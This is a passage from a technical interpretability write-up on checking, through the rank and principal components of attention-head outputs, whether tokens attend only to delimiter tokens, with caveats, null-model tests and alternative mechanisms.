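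Some variants of softmax produce exact zeros. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) subtracts a learned offset from each weight and replaces negative results with zero. A strict rank count could then work, since leaked weights can be exactly zero. But the remaining weights no longer sum to 1, and their sum can differ between tokens. With two delimiters, the outputs may therefore spread over the plane instead of staying on a segment, giving a centred dimension of two.

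### Delimiters that change between inputs

Pooling several inputs can raise the rank even without any leak. Suppose $N$ inputs share the value vector of BOS but each has its own value vector for the separator. The outputs then lie on $N$ segments that meet at the BOS vector. Their rank can reach $N+1$ and their centred dimension $N$, if the head has enough dimensions. If the BOS vector also varies between inputs, these limits become $2N$ and $2N-1$. Within each input, the limits are still two and one.

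Learned position embeddings can raise the rank. The model adds them to the token embeddings before the first layer, so a separator at position 5 has a different value vector from one at position 9. In the example, if those vectors are $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,2,1)$, pooling both inputs gives a rank of three. Rotary embeddings, which many current language models use, don't cause this problem in the first layer. They act only on queries and keys, as Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, so they change the attention weights but not the value vectors.

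Position embeddings usually add fewer directions than there are positions. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) averaged the residual streams of several models at each position over many texts. The averages traced a smooth curve, and their estimated rank, averaged over layers, was about 8 to 13, depending on the model and the texts. A linear map cannot raise the rank, so the position-dependent part of the separators' value vectors should have a similar limit. Pooling separators from many positions could still raise the rank from the predicted two to about ten.

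After the first layer, a separator may also carry information from the text before it. *SepLLM* (2024) trains language models in which each token can attend only to nearby tokens, separators and the first few tokens of the input, so the model has to condense each stretch of text into the keys and values of its separator. Separators seem to play a similar role even without that restriction. *Nugget* (2023) describes a system that learns to represent a text by a few of its tokens, and the tokens it selects most often are mainly delimiters such as commas.

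A separator that summarises text no longer fits the definition of a delimiter as a token without content. Each separator can then have its own value vector, so with $m$ separators and BOS the rank can reach $m+1$ even within one input. A high rank may then reflect only the separators' content, so it doesn't show that the tokens attend elsewhere.

BOS is safer in a causal transformer, where its value vector at a given layer is the same for every input. The vector does change between layers, so outputs from different layers don't belong in the same matrix. For example, Yona and colleagues found that in several large language models the first attention layer marks the first token, and an MLP neuron then adds a very large vector to it. If the inputs have no BOS, the first token is an ordinary word that differs between inputs, and so does its value vector.

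In a bidirectional transformer, BOS can attend to the whole input, so its value vector can vary from the second layer onwards. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) created the same situation in causal models by letting BOS attend to the whole prompt at one chosen layer. Value vectors in that layer are computed from the residual stream before the update, so the BOS value vector becomes specific to the prompt only in later layers. Those layers also gave less attention to BOS and more to the prompt's content tokens. For a rank check, this one edit would both make a delimiter's value vector vary and increase the leak.

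The simplest remedy is to run the check on one input at a time, if the input contains enough tokens from the group. Otherwise, a researcher can compute $v_1$ and $v_2$ for each input, subtract from each output the nearest point on the line through $v_1$ and $v_2$, and pool the remainders. Even an input with only two such tokens is then useful, because the line is known in advance and outputs that lie off it would contradict the hypothesis.

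### Where to take the measurement

Measuring the residual stream instead of the attention output can add many dimensions. If a group includes 10 kinds of token at 20 positions, the sums of token and position embeddings alone can span 29 dimensions: one for a starting vector, nine for differences between tokens and 19 for differences between positions. A head that adds one more direction would be easy to miss.

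If only the residual stream is available, a researcher can select copies of the same token at the same position, so that the same vector enters the first layer each time. That vector then acts like a bias, and the limits remain two and one. The rank-two prediction therefore also applies to the residual stream of the bracket-counting model, because its 1-tokens all enter the first layer with the same vector.

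In other models this selection may remove the variation that the check depends on. If each delimiter appears once, in a fixed place, the token and its position determine its attention split in the first layer, so every selected output is identical. The delimiters have to vary in number or position, but varying their position brings back the problem with learned position embeddings.

Another option is to subtract the average vector at each position, as Song and Zhong do to separate the effect of position from that of context. This also removes any part of the head's output that depends on position. In Qi and Zhong's sorting model, where attention to BOS grows with output position, subtracting these averages would remove much of the signal.

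### Layer normalisation turns the segment into an arc

Layer normalisation is nonlinear, so it can change the centred dimension. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, breaks it into steps that subtract the mean of a vector's components from each one, rescale the vector to a nearly fixed length, multiply each component by a learned gain and add a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is a linear projection, so it keeps a segment straight. Rescaling moves each point towards or away from the origin onto a sphere, which bends the segment into an arc. The common variant RMSNorm skips the subtraction, and *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes its normalising step as exactly this projection onto a sphere.

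RMSNorm without a learned gain rescales the three outputs in the original example to length $\sqrt{3}$:

$$(0.2, 1.8, 0),\ (1,1,0),\ (1.8,0.2,0) \;\to\; (0.19, 1.72, 0),\ (1.22, 1.22, 0),\ (1.72, 0.19, 0) .$$

The middle point now lies off the line between the other two. After centring, the singular values are 1.53 and 0.31, whereas before the only nonzero one was 1.60. The second component has 4 per cent of the variance, more than it had with the 0.05 leak, although no attention has leaked. With full layer normalisation, the singular values are 1.99 and 0.59, and the second component has 8 per cent of the variance.

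*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) writes a simplified layer normalisation as multiplying each row by a nonzero number, which doesn't change the rank before centring. The arc therefore still has rank two, although the learned bias can raise it to three. The stable rank can change, but *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) proves that RMSNorm multiplies it by at most the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared length of the input vectors. Wu and colleagues also show that many layers of attention and normalisation can settle at any rank from one to full, so a limit derived for one layer should not be applied to a deep stack.

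How much the arc bends depends on the angle between its ends as seen from the origin. For a small angle $\varphi$ in radians, the distance from the arc's midpoint to the straight line joining its ends is about $\varphi/8$ times the length of that line. If the residual stream already contains a long constant vector, the angle is small and the arc is almost straight.

Normalisation can also erase differences in how tokens divide their attention between $v_1$ and $v_2$. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that layer normalisation maps any plane containing the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ to two points. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ lie in such a plane, all outputs on the same side of the line along that direction become identical.

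Most current transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention layer and each MLP, but not the head's output. Normalisation before the attention layer changes the delimiters' value vectors, but they remain fixed if the delimiters' residual streams are fixed, so the prediction for the attention output still holds. The arc appears in the normalised input to the next layer or MLP. In older designs such as BERT, which normalise after each addition, the arc is already in the residual stream.

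A plot can help distinguish bending from leakage. On an arc, the second coordinate varies smoothly with the first, whereas leaks to different content tokens usually scatter the points. This is only a rough guide, because leaked attention can also vary smoothly with the split.

### MLPs add further bends

An MLP can spread a single number over many dimensions. Ignoring normalisation, suppose its input moves along a line segment as $a$ goes from 0 to 1, and its neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron then computes $\max(0, c\,a + d)$ for some constants $c$ and $d$, and its output bends at the value of $a$ where the neuron switches on or off. With bends at $h$ different values of $a$, the MLP's output follows a path of $h+1$ straight pieces, each of which can point in a new direction, so the centred dimension can reach $h+1$.

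A single bend in the output can break the one-component prediction. If the output is $(a, \max(0, a-0.5))$, the splits 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give the points $(0.1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.4)$, which aren't on one line. The number of distinct splits also limits the rank, since four points span at most three dimensions after centring. So a model that labels four regions with four points on a segment could have three components after an MLP, while still using only one number per token to tell the regions apart.

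| Departure from the ideal case | Effect on the count | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention leaks to other tokens | Third singular value up to $M\sqrt{\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2}$ | Set the permitted leak before measuring |
| Attention leaks to a token with a zero value vector | Rank stays at 2; centred dimension can rise to 2 | Check both counts |
| Separator varies across $N$ inputs | Pooled rank up to $N+1$; centred dimension up to $N$ | Test each input separately, or pool distances from each input's own line |
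| BOS and separator both vary | Pooled rank up to $2N$; centred dimension up to $2N-1$ | As above |
| Measurement in the residual stream | Extra dimensions from tokens and positions | Measure the attention output |
| Normalisation after the head | Centred dimension can rise to 2; a learned bias can raise the rank to 3 | Measure before normalisation |
| ReLU MLP with $h$ bends | Centred dimension up to $h+1$ | Measure before the MLP |

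## How common low rank is in attention outputs

Attention outputs can have low rank for reasons unrelated to delimiters, so how much a low-rank finding counts as evidence depends on how common low rank is in other heads, other models and untrained networks. Estimates of how common it is depend partly on which measure of effective rank researchers use.

### Measures of effective rank

A common measure is the number of principal components needed for 90 per cent of the variance. To find it, add up the squared singular values from the largest down and stop when the running total reaches 90 per cent of the whole. The participation ratio is

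$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4} ,$$

and the stable rank, which Fesser and colleagues used for their sink model, is $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 / \sigma_1^2$. Another measure, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, is based on entropy. It divides each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares $p_k$, and equals $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k)$.

Suppose the singular values are 6, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares are 36, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 50. The first three components explain 88 per cent of the variance, so four are needed to reach 90 per cent. The table compares this list with a simpler one of two equal singular values and four zeros.

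| Measure | 6, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 6 | 2 |
| Components for 90 per cent of variance | 4 | 2 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 4.8 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.9 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1.4 | 2 |

The choice of measure even changes which matrix has more dimensions. The participation ratio and the stable rank depend mostly on the largest singular values, so they are lower for the first matrix than for the second. The other measures give more weight to the small singular values and are higher for the first matrix.

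None of these numbers is a good substitute for the delimiter check. The stable rank of the first list rounds to one, the dimension expected for two delimiters after centring, but 28 per cent of the variance lies outside the first component. It is simpler to report that share and compare it with the attention leakage allowed under the hypothesis.

Effective rank is also easy to over-interpret. *E06 — PCA Dimensionality*, a guide from Mechanistic Validity, uses the 90 per cent count and the participation ratio. It treats a value far below the number of available dimensions as a sign that a head performs a simple projection. But every head meets that condition when its output is measured in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and each head has 128, so a head's output can span at most about 3 per cent of the stream's dimensions.

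### Dimensional collapse in language models

Attention outputs have fewer effective dimensions than MLP outputs and the residual stream, though still far more than two, according to the broadest survey of them, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Wang, Ge and colleagues studied GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with some further tests on smaller models. They measured the attention output of a whole layer, which is the sum over its heads. For each measurement, they collected 10 million vectors from ordinary text or code, subtracted the mean and computed the singular values.

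By the entropy-based measure, attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60 per cent of the full dimension, compared with around 90 per cent for the other two. The detailed figures come from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1 per cent of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Dimensions needed to recover over 99 per cent of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

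To get the second row, Wang and colleagues replaced the vectors with zeros, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then restored the leading components until they had undone over 99 per cent of the damage. Unlike a share of variance, this measures how much the model's predictions depend on the components. But it is an average over ordinary text, so a direction that hardly affects it could still be essential for a particular task.

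The pattern has exceptions in which the attention output has a higher effective rank than the residual stream. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for the attention output and 990 for the residual stream. In Qwen3-8B on computer code, it was 2,410 for the attention output and 2,000 for the residual stream.

In most of the models, attention outputs have fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so this observation gives almost no support to a specific mechanism. A rank of two would still be surprising. The effective rank in the Llama layer was about 2,523. If all 32 of its heads attended only to the same two delimiters, with fixed value vectors, the earlier derivation would limit the rank to 33 before centring and 32 after.

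Much of the missing rank comes from the output matrix. Let $Z$ contain the heads' outputs side by side before they pass through that matrix, so that the layer's output is $O = ZW_O$, with tokens as rows. The variance of $O$ along a unit direction $e$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Oe) = \mathrm{Var}(Z\hat v)\,\lVert v \rVert^2 , \qquad v = W_O e, \quad \hat v = v/\lVert v \rVert .$$

The first factor is the variance that the heads supply, and the second is how strongly the output matrix passes it on. Wang and colleagues found that the heads mostly determine the largest singular values of $O$, while the output matrix is the main reason the smallest ones are so small. The output matrix is the same whatever the tokens attend to, so low rank caused by that matrix is not evidence about attention.

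Other studies report much lower figures, partly because they use other measures. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, measured the stable rank of the queries, keys and values in Llama 70B. It was about 0.1 per cent of the maximum possible for queries and keys, and about 0.5 per cent for values. These are not attention outputs, but a change of measure alone can produce a difference this large. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and 999 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 1.1, or 0.1 per cent of the maximum, while its entropy-based effective rank is about 723, or 72 per cent. Data with a large mean can have a spectrum like this if the mean is not subtracted.

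Measured rank also depends on the sample. Wang and colleagues found an entropy-based effective rank of 656 out of a possible 768 for the residual stream in the middle of GPT-2. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, applied the same formula to a small set of sentences and got 4.2 at layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2. The activations from a 20-token sentence cannot have an effective rank above 20, and Kalvakolanu's formula has no centring step. A fair baseline for a delimiter check therefore has to use the same kind of matrix, with the same number of rows, centring and inputs.

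### Why attention lowers rank without delimiters

The head dimension limits the rank of a single head's output, but it doesn't explain why a whole layer's output has less than full rank. In a standard transformer, the head dimensions add up to the width of the residual stream, so the heads could together span it if each wrote to different directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap.

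Averaging also lowers the effective rank, even in an untrained head. With small random weights, all the attention scores are close to zero, so in a causal transformer each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Suppose 64 tokens have exactly even attention and perpendicular value vectors of length 1. The outputs have rank 64, but their squared singular values add up to $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{64} = 4.74$ and the fourth powers add up to 7.86, so the participation ratio before centring is $4.74^2/7.86$, or about 2.9. Someone who expected a rank of two or three could easily mistake this for evidence for their hypothesis. The ratio is low because tokens late in the sequence average over nearly the same set and so receive nearly the same vector.

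Repeated averaging has a stronger effect, called rank collapse. In 2021 Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas studied networks made only of attention layers, without MLPs or skip connections. (A skip connection adds a layer's input back to its output, which maintains the residual stream.) They proved that the tokens' vectors in these networks converge towards a single vector. Kalvakolanu summarises the result as the differences between tokens shrinking like $c^{3^l}$ after $l$ layers, where $c$ depends on the query and key weights. If $c$ is 0.9, the differences shrink to about 6 per cent of their original size after three layers and to less than a hundred-billionth after five.

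The end point has rank one and centred dimension zero. A head in which every token attends to the same single delimiter produces the same values, so finding them in a deep network without skip connections would not be evidence that the head attends to a delimiter.

Later work found that the collapse depends heavily on the network's other components. Wu and colleagues proved that it still happens with a causal mask, because every token can attend to the first one, directly or through others, and that it is slower when tokens attend only to their neighbours. They also tested versions of BERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. With attention alone, the differences between tokens shrank exponentially under every mask they tried. In randomly initialised models, adding layer normalisation was enough to stop this.

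The complete pretrained models in the same study, BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT, all kept full rank, although their token vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions in later layers. Vectors that share a large common part can have a stable rank near one before centring and a much higher one after it, which is another reason to report both. The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues have a residual stream, so the 2021 theorem doesn't cover them either.

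### Tokens that cluster by attention sink

In ordinary language models, attention sinks can create something close to the delimiter case. Zhang and colleagues, who coloured the tokens of a Phi-3 Medium prompt by their principal components, call the process "catch, tag, release". Many tokens attend to the same sink, and the head tags them all with roughly the same vector. The tokens then continue through the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag to identify which tokens belong together.

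With two sinks, attention outputs should lie on a line segment, as in the two-delimiter case, and sinks are often delimiters. The revised version of the study, *Attention Sinks* (2025), lists the first token and punctuation marks as common sinks. Because the punctuation sinks depend on the prompt, the prediction is reliable only within a single prompt.

The grouping in the PCA plot adds less evidence than it might seem to. If a token gives most of its attention to one sink, its output will usually lie near that sink's value vector, so the attention map already implies the groups. The causal mask also prevents tokens before the second sink from attending to it, so even a head with no preference between the sinks would separate earlier tokens from later ones.

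The similar grouping in the residual stream at layer 17 is more informative, because the head is in layer 3 and the layers in between could have overwritten or obscured the tag. However, later heads may have recreated the grouping by attending to the same sinks.

To look for evidence that the model uses the tags, Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium to half its size in three ways. OATS, a method that keeps the low-rank parts of the weight matrices, preserved sinks that the other two methods lost. All three compressed models scored similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the prompt contained no worked examples. As examples were added, the OATS model scored higher than the other two, while the model compressed with SparseGPT did not improve. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart. But compression changes the whole network, so the sinks may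 not be the cause of the difference.

Sinks of this kind appear to be widespread. According to *Attention Sinks*, the mechanism involves more heads in reasoning models and explains more of the variance there. In the same study, probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's vectors) showed that the tags carry information such as whether a statement is true. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues describe another class of sinks, found in 11 model families, that behave differently from BOS.

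In a pretrained language model, a head's outputs on one prompt may commonly lie near a line. A researcher can check this by measuring every head in the model the same way. If a third of the heads have outputs as close to a line as those of the head being studied, that head's low rank is weak evidence that it does anything special.

### Comparing with randomised networks

A small model may have only one or two heads, which leaves little to compare with, but randomised copies of the network can serve as a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such null models for interpretability research in general. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it did not correct for testing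 many regions at once.

The paper reproduces the mistake using PCA. It passes 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, and some principal components correlate significantly, at the 5 per cent level, with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of components tested would remove this result.

Other false findings remain after such a correction. When the researchers trained probes to detect sentiment in 1,000 sentences, the probes did far better than guessing at every layer of the pretrained BERT, but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave better results than the random copies. The random copies do well because much of the information is already in the words themselves, and random layers don't destroy it.

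The test works as follows. Choose a statistic $T$ that is larger when the explanation fits better. Compute it for the trained network, then for $B$ randomised copies, using the same inputs and the same analysis each time. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1} .$$

If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With $B$ copies, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so getting below 0.05 requires at least 20 copies.

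The paper applies this test to probes, but the test can be adapted to rank. For one head and two delimiters, a natural statistic is the share of centred variance in the first component, measured on each input separately and then averaged.

Which weights to randomise depends on the explanation that the researcher wants to rule out:

- **All weights.** This tests whether the architecture and the inputs are enough to produce the low rank.
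- **The head's query and key matrices.** This changes where tokens attend but keeps the value vectors, so it is the most relevant null for a claim about attention. In the two-layer network that Zhang and colleagues analysed, whose value matrix has rank one, every copy would score as high as the original and $p$ would correctly be 1.
- **The head's value and output matrices.** Here the hypothesis predicts that the score will stay high. If tokens attend only to two delimiters, their outputs lie on a line whatever the value vectors are.

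The researchers faced a similar choice when they tested whether Pythia-160M, a small language model, encodes the locations of places. They kept its trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Comparing the trained layers with the random ones showed what the trained layers added to the embeddings, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

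Some nulls that work for probes are useless for testing rank. The paper lists random rotations of a network's vectors as an option that takes little compute, but rotating the attention outputs leaves all their singular values unchanged. Shuffling the labels also leaves them unchanged, since PCA doesn't use labels.

The size of the random weights also matters. At the small scale typical of an untrained network, they spread attention nearly evenly, so almost any trained head will look different. A fairer comparison rescales the random queries and keys until their attention is about as concentrated as the trained head's.

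The obvious test statistic, the first component's share of the variance, could fail for the bracket-counting model of Golkar and colleagues. The model's sequences contain four kinds of token and it has no positional encoding, so each first-layer head has only four distinct value vectors, and its outputs have rank at most four whatever the weights. If a randomised head attends almost evenly, nearly all its attention goes to zeros and ones, because only 8 of the 512 tokens are brackets. Its outputs then lie close to the line between the value vectors of those two tokens, so the first component has most of the variance even though the head practically ignores the brackets. The trained head could score only slightly higher, and the test could return a large p-value even though the hypothesis is true. Measuring distances from the line through the brackets' value vectors avoids the problem, because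 the randomised outputs lie along a different line.

A large p-value therefore means that the measured statistic gives the hypothesis little support, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the attention weights. A small p-value rules out only the kind of randomness that the researcher built into the copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. For instance, if every token in the group attended to the same two content tokens, the first component would explain just as much of the variance, and the p-value would be just as small.

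## When different mechanisms give the same rank

Different mechanisms can give attention outputs of rank two. Comparing the outputs with null models cannot distinguish these mechanisms, so a researcher also needs tests in which they would produce different results.

Competing explanations can fit the same network, even a tiny one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough to list all its subnetworks. Many of these computed the function perfectly on their own, and a single subnetwork could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network's internal states perfectly under interventions.

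### The same outputs without delimiters

In the three-token example, the tokens gave 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of their attention to BOS, with value vector $(2,0,0)$, and the rest to a separator, with value vector $(0,2,0)$. Now take three content tokens with value vectors $(0.2,1.8,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1.8,0.2,0)$, each attending only to itself. The matrix of attention weights is then the identity, so

$$O = IV = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.8 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1.8 & 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

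which is the output matrix of the delimiter example. The rank, the singular values and the PCA plot are all the same, and so is anything else that a researcher could compute from the outputs alone.

This alternative mechanism is fairly plausible. A head that attends only to the current token applies a fixed linear map to that token's residual stream. If the residual stream contains a number that varies between tokens, the map can write that number along a line. A head that splits its attention between two fixed delimiters also rewrites information the token already had, so the two heads can do the same job.

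Mixtures of the two mechanisms can also produce the same output. Suppose a token attends to both delimiters and to the content token with value vector $(1,1,0)$. The attention weights $(0.5-s,\ 0.5-s,\ 2s)$ produce the output $(1,1,0)$ for every $s$ from 0 to 0.5.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved a general version in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). A token's attention weights can change without changing its output if the changes sum to zero and the value vectors, weighted by those changes, also sum to zero. With $n$ tokens and head dimension $d$, at least $n-d-1$ independent changes meet both conditions. A BERT head has dimension 64, so an input of 128 tokens allows at least 63.

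The theorem limits what someone can infer from the outputs. A researcher who has the network can read the attention weights directly, but may still want to know which parts of them matter. Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this eliminated the peak of attention to separators in the middle layers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that the resulting weights are no longer a probability distribution, and proposes a different projection that keeps them a probability distribution.

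### Other routes to rank two

**The head's weights may allow only two output directions.** If the value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ equals $u_1 r_1^\top + u_2 r_2^\top$, then

$$o_i = (r_1 \cdot \bar x_i)\,u_1 + (r_2 \cdot \bar x_i)\,u_2 , \qquad \bar x_i = \sum_j A_{ij} x_j ,$$

and every output lies in the plane of $u_1$ and $u_2$, whatever the tokens attend to. The centred dimension can be two here, so finding only one would count against this rival. But a matrix of rank one with a bias $b$ gives $o_i = (r \cdot \bar x_i)\,u + b$. These outputs lie on a line that can miss the origin, with rank two and a centred dimension of one, just as for two delimiters.

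A researcher can check for this rival explanation by computing the singular values of $W_O W_V$. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) did this with the biases folded into the matrix and found that only a few singular directions matter for particular tasks, even in heads that earlier work had described as having a single function. That doesn't mean the matrix has low rank, because directions that a task doesn't need can still have large singular values.

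**Content tokens may have value vectors on one line or in one plane.** If each value vector is $v_j = p + c_j d$, then

$$o_i = p + \Big(\sum_j A_{ij} c_j\Big) d ,$$

because the attention weights sum to 1. Again the rank is at most two and the centred dimension at most one. This happens whenever a head attends to only two kinds of content token with fixed value vectors, such as the zeros and ones in the first layer of the bracket-counting model.

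Position can have a similar effect. Song and Zhong found that the part of GPT-2's residual stream that depends on position is nearly perpendicular to the part that depends on the text, with an average cosine of about 0.05. A head could therefore pick up position and little of the text. The position vectors trace a smooth curve, so those from a short stretch of text lie close to a line, and such a head's value vectors would too.

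**The sample may vary in only two ways.** A head might be able to write in 64 dimensions, but if the chosen inputs change only two quantities, $s_i$ and $t_i$, and the outputs depend on them linearly, then

$$o_i = s_i\,p + t_i\,r$$

and the rank is at most two. An extreme case is a set of inputs made from one template with a choice of two words, which gives only two distinct outputs at a given position. A thousand such rows still have rank at most two. The remedy is more varied inputs, since extra rows of the same kind add nothing.

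### Attention that barely affects the outputs

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the outputs can look as if they came only from delimiters when most of the attention goes to content tokens with value vectors near zero. Suppose each token in the three-token example gives 60 per cent of its attention to such tokens and divides the other 40 per cent between BOS and the separator in the original proportions. Every output shrinks to 0.4 times its original length, but the rank is still two and the centred dimension is still one.

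The tokens also attend to non-delimiters, but only delimiters contribute to their outputs, so this refutes the hypothesis only if it is worded as a claim about where the tokens attend.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) distinguished how much attention a token receives from how much it contributes. They analysed BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, measuring the length of each value vector after multiplying it by its attention weight. Separator tokens received a lot of attention but contributed little, because their value vectors were short. Across separators, attention weight and value-vector length had a rank correlation of $-0.69$, so short vectors largely offset high weights. An attention map therefore exaggerates the influence of separators.

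The same study found that common words have shorter value vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector. Content tokens can therefore also receive attention without contributing much. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes an extreme case in image models, where background patches receive a large share of attention but have value vectors near zero.

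Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested what happens when such tokens lose their attention. In the models they studied, which take both images and text, a few image tokens attract attention whatever the question is. They edited those tokens' keys but not their value vectors. In four models, the share of the question's attention that went to the main text sink rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while accuracy changed by at most three points. In the Gemma-4 models, however, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and dominated the attention output of their layers, so researchers need to measure the value vectors rather than assume that sinks are empty.

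The contributions of content tokens can also cancel in the output, for example if two tokens have opposite value vectors and get equal attention. Fesser and colleagues point out that little cancellation is possible once nearly all the attention goes to one token.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that takes account of both length and direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (A_{ij} v_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} .$$

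For each receiving token, these contributions sum to 1, and a negative contribution means that a token pushes against the overall output. In four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set value vectors to zero in the order given by several measures of importance. Contribution weights best indicated how much the model's predictions would worsen, and raw attention weights were the worst indicator. They left attention sinks out of the main test, so this ranking of the measures applies to other tokens.

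A token's contribution can differ from its share of attention, even when all the value vectors have equal length. In the delimiter example, the first token gives BOS 0.1 of its attention, but by this measure BOS contributes only 0.012 of the first token's output. The measure helps find tokens that look more or less important in an attention map than they are, but the coordinate test below requires the attention weights themselves.

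### Comparing the planes

The hypothesis predicts which plane the outputs lie in as well as how many dimensions they span. A researcher can check the plane by comparing the span of $v_1$ and $v_2$ with the span of the first two singular directions of the uncentred outputs.

The comparison uses principal angles. Let the columns of $P$ be two perpendicular unit vectors in one plane, and let the columns of $Q$ be two in the other. The singular values of $P^\top Q$ are the cosines of the two principal angles. Both angles are zero if the planes coincide. Different planes can share a line, which makes the smaller angle zero, so the larger angle is the one to check. For example, the plane of $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and the plane of $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees.

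The angles between two random planes in 64 dimensions are typically around 75 and 85 degrees, so two small angles are unlikely to be a coincidence in a head of that size. In a head with two dimensions, the angles are always zero, so the comparison is useless.

This test rules out content tokens whose value vectors share a different plane. It cannot rule out a value-output matrix of rank two, because the same matrix produces $v_1$, $v_2$ and every other value vector, so they all lie in the same plane. The self-attending tokens also pass the test.

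It might seem simpler to compare the first principal direction with $v_1$ and the second with $v_2$. But principal directions are always perpendicular, while $v_1$ and $v_2$ need not be. Individual directions are also unstable when their singular values are close. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove that if a disturbance $E$ changes a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, the angle $\theta$ by which the $j$th eigenvector turns satisfies

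$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\lVert E\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})} ,$$

where $\lVert E\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $E$. For the first eigenvector, only the gap below it counts. Here the matrix is $O^\top O$, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $O$.

In the delimiter example, the eigenvalues are 6, 2.56 and 0. A disturbance that adds 0.1 to the off-diagonal entries linking the first two eigenvectors turns them by 1.7 degrees. If the eigenvalues were 4.1, 4.0 and 0, the same disturbance would turn them by 32 degrees. In both cases, the plane they span stays the same. The stability of that plane depends on the gap between the second and third eigenvalues. Two runs can therefore give very different principal directions but the same plane.

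After centring, the hypothesis predicts variation along only one direction, $v_1 - v_2$. Comparing this direction with the first principal component is reliable as long as the tokens split their attention differently enough for that component to stand out from the variation caused by leaked attention.

### Predicting each point from its attention weight

A stricter test predicts where each output lies. The coordinate of output $i$ along the line from $v_2$ to $v_1$ is

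$$t_i = \frac{(o_i - v_2)\cdot(v_1 - v_2)}{\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert^2} ,$$

and under the hypothesis it equals $A_{i1}$, the attention weight on BOS. The delimiter example gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for both. The self-attending tokens have the same coordinates, but their attention weights on BOS are all zero, so they fail.

**The prediction should have no fitted slope or intercept.** In the example where 60 per cent of the attention goes to content tokens with zero value vectors, the weights on BOS are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.36, while the coordinates are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.66. A regression would fit these points perfectly, with slope 1 and intercept 0.3, and the perfect fit would obscure that most of the attention goes elsewhere. The unfitted prediction is wrong by 0.3 for every token.

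The coordinate captures only errors along the line. The complete error is

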